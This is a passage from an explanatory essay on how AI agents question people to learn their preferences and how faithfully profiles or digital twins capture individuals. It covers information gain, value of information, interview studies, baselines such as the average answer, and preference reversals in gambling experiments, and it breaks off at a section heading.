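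Even with a good model of human behaviour, somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. An economist who regards expected utility theory as the standard of rational choice would want an agent to correct lottery choices that violate it, but the scoring in the lottery experiment treats those choices as preferences to reproduce. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a problem of this type and found that they disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side, so an agent that asked them whether their choice was a mistake would have got different answers before and after the argument.

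## Asking questions that bring out unformulated preferences

An agent can ask its principal questions instead of waiting for them to choose something. Ana told her agent that she doesn't mind either way on most evenings, so a sensible first question is which evenings she does mind. Suppose she answers only that music on Fridays would be a problem. The agent then has to decide whether to ask another question, and which one.

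The agent can think of four explanations and has no reason to favour any of them. Ana may keep a religious observance on Friday evenings. She may have a weekly call with her sister at seven. Her sister's young son may stay over on Fridays and go to bed at nine. Or she may work an early shift on Saturdays and need to sleep.

### How much a question can tell

Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is. It is calculated in bits as H = −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the probability of each explanation. Four equally likely explanations have an entropy of 2 bits, and the agent would need two yes-or-no questions to identify the right one if each question halved the list.

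The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer:

EIG(q) = H(before) − Σ P(y)·H(after y),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, trace the measure to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956.

Asked "Would it help if the music stopped at nine?", Ana would say yes if her reason is her nephew or her shift, and no if it is the call or the observance. Either answer leaves two explanations and 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If the question is instead "Is it because of work?", a yes has probability 1/4 and leaves no uncertainty. A no has probability 3/4 and leaves three explanations, or log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so the gain is 2 − 0.75 × 1.585 = 0.81 bits.

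Both calculations assume that each explanation determines Ana's answer, but often it doesn't. Asked whether she is sensitive to noise, she might say yes half the time whatever her reason for wanting quiet. The agent couldn't predict her answer, but it would learn nothing from it. An equivalent formula accounts for this by starting with the uncertainty about the answer and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the truth. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it with a guessing game about a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" is uncertain (0.97 bits), but most of that uncertainty disappears once you know who the person is (0.17 bits remain), so the gain is 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is about as uncertain (0.89 bits), but nearly all of that uncertainty remains once you know who the person is (0.88 bits), so the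 gain is 0.01 bits.

Language models write good questions but are poor at choosing between them. When Choudhury and colleagues simply prompted GPT-4o to play 20 Questions about animals, it found the animal in 45% of games. It succeeded in 93% when a program calculated the information gain of each question GPT-4o proposed and asked the one with the highest. When GPT-4o picked from its own candidates without the calculation, it succeeded in 70%. The program also had to discard any guess that contradicted an earlier answer. Without that check, success fell to 25%, because GPT-4o kept proposing animals already ruled out.

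A model can also learn to do some of this itself. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a small language model to copy a program that chooses questions by information gain. In a film task, the model asked simulated users to compare ten pairs of films they had seen and then recommended a new one. On average, its recommendation ranked in the middle of the user's own list before training and about a tenth of the way down afterwards. Little of the skill carried over to a kind of task it had not trained on.

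### Whether the answer is worth having

Information gain does not account for what the agent will do with the answer. "Does it have to do with your sister?" also splits the four explanations two and two, so it yields 1 bit. Suppose the agent is choosing between two proposals to put to the neighbours, no music on Fridays or music until nine, and scores each from 0 to 10 by how well it would turn out for Ana. No music scores 8 whatever her reason, because it protects her evening but uses up some goodwill. Music until nine scores 10 if the reason is her nephew or her shift, and 0 if it is the call or the observance. If the agent asks nothing, the expected scores are 8 for no music and 5 for music until nine, so it would propose no music.

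The value of information is the score the agent can expect if it asks first, minus the score it can expect if it acts now:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y)·max EU(a after y) − max EU(a now),

where EU is the expected score of a proposal a, and "max" picks the best proposal.

| Question | Information gain | Expected score after asking | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would it help if the music stopped at nine? | 1 bit | 9 | 1 |
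| Is it because of work? | 0.81 bits | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Does it have to do with your sister? | 1 bit | 8 | 0 |

Either answer to the question about Ana's sister would leave one explanation that suits each proposal, so the agent would propose no music whichever answer she gave. Asking about her family would serve no purpose. The question about nine o'clock is the most useful, and it also lets Ana keep her reason private.

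Answering a question also takes the user time and effort. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent subtract a penalty for this from the value of each question and ask the one with the highest result. Once no question is worth its penalty, the agent acts. If each question uses up 0.6 points of Ana's patience, only the one about nine o'clock is worth asking. The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's reported confidence reaches a threshold, but somebody has to set that threshold for each task, and confidence doesn't reflect how bad a mistake would be. Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, with different penalties per question. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

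Sometimes an agent can learn as much by acting and letting the user correct it as by asking first. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an agent that simulates both options before it chooses. On a household planning test, it satisfied 56–59% of the simulated user's preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. In another test, where users could easily correct a wrong answer, the agent's simulations often showed no benefit from asking first. Ana's agent could reasonably pick a playlist this way and wait for complaints, but it couldn't reveal her observance without asking, because a correction wouldn't make Ben and Chloe forget it. Thinking longer doesn't seem to help general-purpose reasoning models find this balance, since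 in the same experiments they asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

Like Bayes' rule, these calculations cover only the candidates on the agent's list, so they assign no value to a question's chance of uncovering an observance that isn't on it. Choudhury et al. and Dong et al. also limit their agents to multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, because the agent has to estimate the probability of every answer in advance. An open question such as "What are your Fridays usually like?" is much harder to score, but it gives Ana a chance to mention something the agent hadn't considered.

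### Language models as interviewers

Before language models, a program that asked people to judge examples usually chose them from a fixed pool. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model write its own questions and adapt them to the answers. They called this generative active task elicitation, or GATE, and tried three kinds of question. The model could invent an example for the person to judge, such as an article about yoga and mental health. It could also ask a yes-or-no question or an open-ended one.

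The experiment involved 388 people and three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. People in the GATE groups spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases. Its predictions were better with questioning than with the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three topics, although the study was too small to be confident about the result for stealing bread. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less demanding.

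The email results come closest to showing a preference that someone had not yet formulated. GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse after it read people's paragraphs than when it read nothing. That may be noise, but some participants also described preferences they then didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, and later accepted one ending in .edu. Their general description had left out a case they recognised at once when they saw it, so an agent has reason to show examples as well as ask about principles.

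*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) later measured how many questions models need, testing four small models on three tasks. The models played 20 Questions, answered requests for advice from a simulated user with one to three hidden preferences, and summarised texts for such a user. After every exchange, the model produced a guess, an answer or a summary, and the conversation ended once a judge found that the output met every preference. The ranges below run across models and topics, and a failed conversation counts as the maximum number of turns.

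| Task | Success rate | Average turns | Maximum turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Questions, topic known | 62–95% | 7–13 | 20 |
| 20 Questions, topic unknown | 7–97% | 8–20 | 20 |
| Advice, three preferences | 17–93% | 2–9 | 10 |
| Summaries, three preferences | 44–93% | 3–7 | 10 |

The topic often mattered more than the model. With three hidden preferences, the models succeeded in 87–93% of conversations about medical care, but only 17–50% of those about shopping. When a simulated user who avoids spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai, GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then formality, and then dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B followed each answer with a narrower question, going from cuisine to regions of India, then to dishes from the region the user had named, and then to festivals. It didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

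Even so, a more common problem than failing to ask was that the models discovered a preference and then contradicted it later in the conversation or applied it only partly. Letting the simulated user comment on drafts raised GPT-4o-mini's success on patent summaries from 64% to 100%, which supports the idea of acting first when corrections take little effort.

GPT-4o both simulated the user and acted as the judge in these tests. Other models checked its judging and found that it had followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations. As in the experiment on edits, the simulated users' preferences were already written down, so the results don't show whether questions can bring out a preference that nobody has put into words.

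### Turning a conversation into rules

If models often lose a preference after discovering it, one remedy is to write it down as a rule. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, propose a method called CLIPR:

1. The agent starts with about ten example requests. Each has several acceptable responses, and nothing shows which one the user would prefer.
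2. A language model looks for a feature that varies between the responses and that the conversation hasn't settled, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks about it.
3. When the model judges that it knows enough, or reaches a limit on questions, it writes a numbered list of rules.
4. The agent follows these rules in later decisions. If its accuracy drops unusually far, it can ask another question and propose a revision. It adopts the revision only if the new rules do at least as well on recent decisions that the user has already judged.

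The second step is a rough substitute for calculating the value of information, since a feature that is the same in every option can't change the decision. The third step makes the agent's view of its user short enough for her to read, but it can also change what she said. In one conversation from the study, a participant asked to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and this step turned her request into a rule to avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch.

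CLIPR assumes that the user's preferences stay the same while the agent is in use, that suitable examples exist beforehand and cover the features that matter, and that the user responds to every decision by accepting it or naming the one she wanted. The last two assumptions may not hold for the courtyard. Examples of evenings there would mention Fridays only if whoever wrote them had thought to vary the day of the week. The neighbours also mean to agree on a rule once, so Ana won't have a series of decisions to correct.

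In the user study, 30 people aged 18 to 30 answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences. The researchers compared CLIPR with GATE, which keeps the conversation as it is, and with CIPHER, Gao and colleagues' method for learning from edits. On decisions similar to the examples, CLIPR was right 84% of the time, GATE 70% and CIPHER 61%. On unfamiliar decisions, the figures were 87%, 85% and 81%, and CLIPR's lead over GATE was no longer statistically significant. So writing rules helped most in familiar situations, although a general rule ought to be most useful in new ones.

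Participants rated CLIPR as less effortful and less frustrating than the other two methods, and all but one agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately. But people can spot a wrong rule more easily than a missing one. Ana would probably agree that "prefers quiet evenings" describes her, but might not notice that the list leaves out Fridays. Hyk and Saisubramanian also kept the preference profile fixed across the three methods, so the accuracy figures mainly show how well each method represents a given set of preferences.

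### Thirty students and ten shareholder proposals

A class at Stanford's business school tested something closer to what Ana needs, an agent that can vote for her on questions they haven't discussed. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (2026), which the instructor wrote with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes the test. Thirty undergraduates first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that the teachers would use their votes to score an agent. Each student then talked to Claude about how they would vote in general. A program saved each student's answers in a file and added it to the instructions for that student's agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents voted on the same ten proposals and matched their students 62% of the time on average, with two agents matching on all ten.

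The students could run the interviews however they liked, and several changed the format:

- One student answered about twenty questions and noticed that they mostly concerned issues she had already covered in her opening statement. She asked for ten quick questions that Claude expected her to find hard, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare. Her agent scored ten out of ten.
- Another answered only a few questions, then told Claude to challenge his views and see whether he could defend them. Claude summarised what it had learned as they went, and he reacted to the summaries. His agent also got all ten right.
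- A third gave five long answers that set out his reasoning, with the evidence he would trust and the exceptions he would make. For example, he wanted his reasoning about emissions to cover deforestation too, but not ESG (environmental, social and governance) issues in general.
- A fourth let Claude choose ten questions, then asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on matters they hadn't discussed. Claude suggested that he wanted companies to be transparent but didn't want to restrict them. He agreed, though he had never put it that way himself.

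The fourth student's experience is a plausible example of an agent formulating a preference on its principal's behalf. He may have already held the view but lacked the words for it, or he may have adopted it because it sounded right. Whether questioning changes people's views is a separate problem. The post doesn't include his agent's score.

The 62% average is hard to interpret without a better baseline. The post compares it with the 50% an agent would get by flipping coins, but that is the wrong comparison if the votes were lopsided. If 65% of students, on average, took the more popular side of each proposal, an agent that always voted with the majority would score 65% without interviewing anyone. At least some of the ten proposals were probably lopsided, since the class later picked out the three most divisive for a simulated legislature. The post gives no score for an agent without a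 profile, so the interviews may have added anywhere from zero to twelve points.

The two perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. According to the post, there is about a 1 in 4,600 chance that coin flipping would produce them. A coin flipper has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten out of ten, so the post's figure is about right for at least two perfect scores among 22 agents, but for all thirty the chance is about 1 in 2,500. The average had already suggested that the agents were doing better than coin flips, so a more useful comparison is with agents that are right 62% of the time. If votes are independent, such an agent gets all ten right with probability 0.62¹⁰, or about 0.8%, and a group of thirty would have at least two perfect scores about 2.6% of the time.

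That is still unusual, but some students are surely easier to predict than others. An agent that is right 80% of the time gets ten out of ten in 11% of tests. Votes on similar proposals also tend to go together, which makes perfect scores more common than the 11% calculated above. The two successful students may have found better ways to train an agent, or they may just have held unusually consistent views. To find out, the class would have to assign the methods at random and test them on new proposals. The post calls for repeated tests.

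### What questioning can miss

Questions tend to cluster on topics the person has already covered. This happened to the first student, to the fourth, whose ten questions were also too narrow, and to Qwen in Mumbai. Calculating information gain should help, because it is low for questions whose answers the agent can already predict. Asking for hard questions is a reasonable substitute, but the answer can be hard for the agent to predict or hard for the person to give. If Claude can't predict a student's view on gun control but she knows it herself, the question is informative. If she doesn't know either, her answer may be close to random, like the one about thrash metal, and Claude may record it as a firm position.

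Leading questions are harder to avoid than they seem. *SparkMe* (2026), which tests an AI interviewer, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the person's last answer. By this standard, "Since you need your sleep, shall I ask for quiet after nine?" is leading, because it supplies a reason that Ana never gave. An invented article in GATE is also leading, as is most of what Claude said in the debate. A researcher who wants to know what people already think has good reason to avoid all such prompts. But an agent looking for unformulated preferences sometimes has to introduce something new, such as a shoe that a runner has never heard of. It can still avoid presupposing the answer, and it can record which ideas came from the principal and which were its own.

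People also get tired and stop answering. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) multiplies a question's expected information gain by the probability that the person will respond. If Ana has a 50% chance of answering a 1-bit question, it counts for 0.5 bits. The 0.81-bit question about work is then the better choice if she is sure to answer it. A refusal can also be informative. If she answers everything except why Fridays matter, the observance becomes a more likely explanation, even if she didn't mean to reveal it.

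Even a long interview may not give an agent the information it needs to make decisions. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tests whether a model can predict someone's answers to multiple-choice dilemmas from an interview transcript, and concludes that interviews reveal traits but not decision policies. Ana might spend an hour truthfully describing herself as easygoing and sociable, and an agent that relied on those traits would vote for music on Fridays.

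Finally, an agent can record a person's position correctly but miss how much it matters to them. The vote test couldn't detect this, because an agent that matches a student on all ten proposals gets a perfect score even if it has no record of which one she cares about most. The problem appeared when the same agents began trading votes. One student saw her agent concede on the proposal she cared about most, and wondered whether she had told it what she believed but not how strongly. An agent can ask about intensity directly. For instance, it could ask Ana how many other evenings of loud music she would accept in return for quiet Fridays. If she says all six, the agent has learned how strong her preference is, which "prefers no music on Fridays" leaves out. If she refuses to make the trade, the agent should record the refusal itself instead of treating it as a very large number.

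## How much of the individual a profile captures

If 80 out of 100 people answer yes to a question, a program that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time without using any information about the individuals. It is wrong about all 20 people who differ from the majority. This is why the 62% score of the students' voting agents was hard to interpret, and the same problem affects much of the research on how well a language model can stand in for a particular person.

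Ratings can make the problem even harder to see. Suppose everyone in a large building rates four statements from 0 to 100. On average, they give 90 to locking the gate at night, 5 to burning rubbish in the courtyard, and 70 each to music on Saturdays and music on Fridays. Ana gives the same ratings, except that she gives Friday music a 0. A profile that predicts the average ratings for everyone is off by 70 points on Ana's rating of Friday music and exactly right on her other three. Its mean error for her is 17.5 points, which researchers would usually report as an accuracy of 82.5%, and the correlation between its predictions and her ratings is 0.66. Both scores look respectable, even though the profile misses the only difference between Ana and the building's average.

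### Measures that look for the person

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, split each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Individual fidelity depends on the deviations. If z is a person's answer, ẑ is the prediction and z̄ is the question's average, their main score is

de-meaned R² = [corr(z − z̄, ẑ − z̄)]²,

where the correlation runs over every pair of a person and a question. A score of 0 means that the predictions don't track who departs from the average or in which direction. The profile that gives everyone the average rating predicts a deviation of zero each time, so it explains nothing. Other researchers take one question at a time and correlate the predictions with the answers across people. Their scores look higher because they don't square them (a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an R² of 0.04).

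A simpler check is to use the average answer across people as a baseline. If a profile of Ana predicts her answers no better than that baseline does, its accuracy is no evidence that it captures anything specific to her.

Researchers also compare the spread of the predicted answers with the spread of the real ones, usually by dividing the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio below 1 means that the model makes people look more alike than they are. A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the model matched the right answers to the right people. Ahn and his co-authors point out that shuffling the predictions so that each went to the wrong person would change neither the average nor the spread.

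Few studies test whether a language model predicts a person's answers better than the average answer would. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of people. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how accurately the average answer would have predicted them.

### Two-hour interviews

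*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known hopeful result. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on current issues. The researchers then gave a language model each person's full transcript, told it to imitate that person, and asked it 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. Its answers matched the person's 69% of the time. Participants repeated only 81% of their own answers two weeks later, so the researchers divided 69% by 81% and reported a normalised accuracy of 85%.

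Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since a model shouldn't be expected to predict Ana's answers better than Ana does. But the resulting score still includes everything a program could get right without knowing her. A 2026 revision of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 and drops questions that closely resembled the interview's, provides the accuracies needed to calculate how much that is. The last two columns below are calculated from those accuracies. The final column sets the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer at 0% and the person's own consistency at 100%.

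| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Share of own consistency | Progress from most common answer to own consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A program that knows nothing about anyone would have a normalised accuracy of 75%. The interviews do carry a good deal of information about individuals. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1%. According to the researchers' own analysis, the interviews state the answer to about one question in ten and give the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four more in ten.

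The interviews did not help with behaviour. Participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 whatever it knew about the person, while always predicting the average choice gives an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without capturing how those values turn into behaviour when something is at stake. An agent that bargains or votes for its principal has to predict that kind of behaviour too. (Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, though the data collection came first.)

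### Digital twins built from 500 answers

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using the public dataset Twin-2K-500. In it, about 2,000 Americans had answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. The researchers gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1 to create a digital twin, a model that answers as that person. They then invited the same people to join 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share an article or apply for a job.

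The twins' accuracy was 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for twins given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for the model with no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. Almost all of the accuracy was therefore achievable without the 500 answers. Personal information helped slightly more with the correlation across people, which rose from 0.08 with no information to 0.145 with demographics and 0.197 with the full record. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the real ones.

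Accuracy scores can also fail to show an improvement. For the question about how much people felt they lacked control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins' answers ranked people much better by how little control they felt, but were still about as far from each person's actual rating.

Park's team had reported much higher correlations. Peng and colleagues explain that the earlier study calculated them across questions for each participant, as in the example where the average profile scored 0.66 for Ana. A model can raise this kind of correlation by predicting that people like locked gates more than burning rubbish. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations both across questions and across people on the Twin-2K-500 data, using six other models and 17 tasks. Accuracy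 ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but most of those across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than random answers would give.

The choice of score has even produced opposite verdicts on twins built from the same records. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the original Twin-2K-500 twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers. When Ahn's group reconstructed that evaluation, the twins reached 89% and the average answer reached 93%. The average also came out ahead in the other three datasets they examined:

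| Data | Model's accuracy | Average answer's accuracy | De-meaned R² | Spread (real = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New studies by Peng and colleagues | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% | 0.63 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% | 0.58 |
| 2016 US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% | 0.99 |
| 40 social science studies | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% | 0.49 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the researchers calculated the average from other participants' answers to the same question, and the models never saw those answers. An agent facing a new question about a courtyard has no such average. Guessing how someone differs from other people is also risky, since a model that guesses badly can score worse than one that doesn't try. Although the twins lost to the average, they did capture a little about each person. When the researchers reassigned each person's predictions to somebody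 else in the same study, de-meaned R² fell from 4.4% to almost zero. The election survey also shows that realistic spread doesn't guarantee accuracy, because its predictions varied almost exactly as much as real answers and still did worse than the average.

Overall scores can also hide which people a model profiles least accurately. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. On openness to experience, which runs from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a typical population. But GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest openness scores, 0.4 for the middle half, and 1.1 for the lowest quarter, which is worse than the random draws. Two small models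 that were given no posts did slightly better overall than GPT-4. The models in this study are old, and newer ones may do better, but an average over all users would hide this kind of failure in any model.

### Why most of the person goes missing

People's inconsistency may explain the shortfall. If someone answers 60 today and 70 next month, a model has no fixed target to predict. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some of the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and their deviations on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.612. If the rest is random noise, stable differences make up 61.2% of the variation between people, and no predictor could explain more than that, a limit called the test-retest ceiling. The twins explain 5.3%, about 9% of that ceiling, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

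(The ceiling for R² is stricter than the consistency figure that Park's team divided by. Suppose someone gives her settled answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Two of her answers agree with each other 82% of the time, because either can be a slip. A model that knew her settled answer would be right 90% of the time, so it could score above 100% on the normalised scale.)

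Of the 61.2 points of stable variation, 54.8 come from differences on particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. The other 6.4 come from people who tend to answer everything higher or lower than others do. In a survey about courtyard music, a general dislike of noise would count toward the 6.4 points and Ana's Fridays toward the 54.8. The twins recovered about a third of the general differences but only a tenth of the question-specific ones. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the question-specific differences, so that answer predicts them quite well.

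The model's own tendencies may make the twins less like the people they represent. Peng's group measured how much the twins' answers differed from three other sets of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference was 0.252 from the real people's answers, 0.175 from the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no information, and 0.132 from those it gave with demographics alone. The researchers conclude that twins rely on the model's typical answer and on demographic stereotypes. That is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect, because two sets of answers from the same model share its quirks and real answers contain noise that no model can match. Even a good twin might therefore be closer to another run of its own model than to its person.

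The later interview study made a similar comparison and found that richer information can reverse the pattern, bringing a twin's answers closer to the person's than to the model's typical ones. With demographics alone, Claude's answers matched those it gave with no information 75% of the time and the real person's 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, they matched the no-information answers 64% of the time and the person's 73%. The spread of its answers also rose from 0.70 to 0.87 of the real spread. The two studies differed in their models, inputs and questions, so it isn't clear which of these caused the reversal.

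Even so, the pull towards the middle seems to reduce accuracy more for some people than for others. Peng's group found that twins tended to be more accurate for people with moderate political views, moderate religious attendance, more education and higher income. In the revised interview study, richer information narrowed the gaps by education, income and politics, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points. The differences are small, but they are not reassuring for Ana.

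Irrelevant inputs explain at least part of the loss. Ten of the Twin-2K-500 questions asked whether people supported particular policies. On these, the twins recovered question-specific differences accounting for 13.4% of the variation between people. On 29 questions that weren't part of the policy task, they recovered only 0.4%, although people's stable differences were about as large as on the policy questions. The personas included party and political ideology, which would help predict policy support but reveal little about how somebody responds to a pricing problem, for example. Ahn's group cautions that the comparison can't show whether the records lacked the information or the model failed to use it.

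The researchers also fitted ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the records. Unlike the twins, it could learn from other people's answers to the question it was predicting. It explained 15.4% of the variation in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much as the twins, so the records contained more than the model had extracted. That is still only a quarter of the test-retest ceiling, and the rest may not be in the records.

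A longer profile does not necessarily help. When Zhang and Ma had models predict answers to personality questions, a selection of closely related inputs worked nearly as well as the full record. Di Cursi's group found that adding more of a person's posts sometimes improved the predictions and sometimes made them worse. In the data from Peng's studies, fine-tuning a model (training it further) on people's survey answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the real spread, but cut the recovery of question-specific differences by more than half. The simulated people then differed from one another about as much as real people do, but most of those differences did not match the real ones.

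### Is a survey the right test?

A developer could reply that this is not much like what an agent does. A digital twin has to predict someone's opinion of hiring algorithms from a personality test. An agent that has ordered a person's groceries for a year only has to predict this week's order from last week's. It sees choices instead of self-descriptions, and it can ask the person when it isn't sure.

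Some of the evidence supports this reply. The 58% recovered from people's earlier answers shows how much an agent could gain from having seen almost the same decision before. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a large German household survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions from the same survey. The best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times that of Peng's twins, and it rose as the twins received more of each person's answers. The correlation was probably high in large part because the inputs were relevant to the questions. A person's answers about work and family life can almost determine their other answers in a household survey. For example, a retired person won't report a long commute.

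But narrow tests can also make an agent look better than it is. In the lottery experiment, the agent that saw people's earlier choices could have predicted most of their new choices without that information. Success in one domain also may not carry over to another. One model in Ahn's comparison was trained on people's answers in 170 social science studies. A version of it explained 7.6% of the variation between people in those studies but 0.7% in 40 new ones, where a general-purpose model without that training explained more.

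The reply therefore works best for decisions that repeat. A profile that holds a year of grocery orders can probably be trusted with the next one. Ana's agent is like the survey twins, because Ana has never faced the question about music. The same is true of any agent that votes on a new proposal or bargains over something its principal has never bought.

### What to measure before a profile speaks for someone

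The studies point to a fairly cheap set of tests that a developer could run on a group of volunteers:

1. Collect decisions of the kind the agent will make, and hide some of them from it. Real choices with consequences are better than survey answers, given how little the interviews helped with the money games.
2. Run the agent with the full profile, with demographics only, and with no profile. Compare all three with the most common or average choice. The improvement matters more than the score.
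3. Give each agent another volunteer's profile. If its predictions for the original volunteer hardly get worse, it wasn't using the profile.
4. Have the volunteers make the same decisions again a few weeks later, to find out how predictable they are.
5. Report the results separately for the volunteers furthest from the average, and compare the spread of the predictions with the real spread.

How accurate a profile needs to be depends on what the agent will use it for. A profile that improves only slightly on the average choice may be good enough to pick someone's playlist, but not to agree on their behalf to give up their Fridays.

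A good result for the group doesn't show that the profile is right about any one member. To test it for a single principal, a developer can count how many decisions the profile gets right among those where the principal disagrees with an agent that has no profile. In the survey of Ana's building, the only such decision would be Friday music, and the average profile would get it wrong. The developer also has to check the decisions on which Ana agrees with everyone else, since a profile that made her unusual about everything would get Friday music right but wrongly unlock the gate.

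## What an agent should do when its principal has no settled view

Tests like these compare a profile with what people say or choose, and they rely on people giving much the same answer however they are asked. For some questions people don't, so an agent looking for a hidden preference may find one that its way of asking created.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between bets in pairs such as this one:

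| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

About an hour later, the students imagined that they owned a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. If choices and prices came from the same underlying preference, a student would ask more for the bet he had chosen. But 127 of the 173 asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Random slips can't explain this, because they would have produced the opposite reversal just as often, and 83% of the students never made that one. The students weren't indifferent either, since they rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later contradicted them.

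Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for the odds, usually by too little. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight.

When 14 students played for real money, with two chances to reconsider each answer, 11 reversed at least once. An experimenter then tried to talk those 11 out of it, and two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released an interview transcript. The student had chosen the safe bet three times, but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein sold him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet, and then bought the safe bet from him for 401, which left him 149 points poorer with neither bet. He laughed and saw the problem, but he still preferred to play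 the safe bet and felt that 399 would be a false price for the long shot.

Economists found this hard to accept. Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* that David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the result. They used special incentives and even had economists run the sessions, in case psychologists made people behave oddly. The reversals persisted, disappearing only in later market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

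This goes further than the problem of many rewards fitting one behaviour, because there may be no fact about which bet the student prefers that is independent of how he is asked. An agent that learned from his choices and one that learned from his prices would build opposite profiles of him, and each profile would fit the data used to build it.

People still have many stable preferences, though. The two bets were worth almost the same, so the experiment gives no reason to think that people would turn down a bet better in every respect. The student's choices were also perfectly consistent with one another, as were his prices for the safe bet. And some preferences should stay the same under any method. Ana would want quiet on Fridays whether her agent asked her to choose between evenings or rate them, although she might refuse to name a price. An agent can reasonably treat a preference as settled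 to the extent that it stays the same across different ways of asking. Repeating the same question is a much weaker test, because the student would have passed it.

### Delegates and trustees

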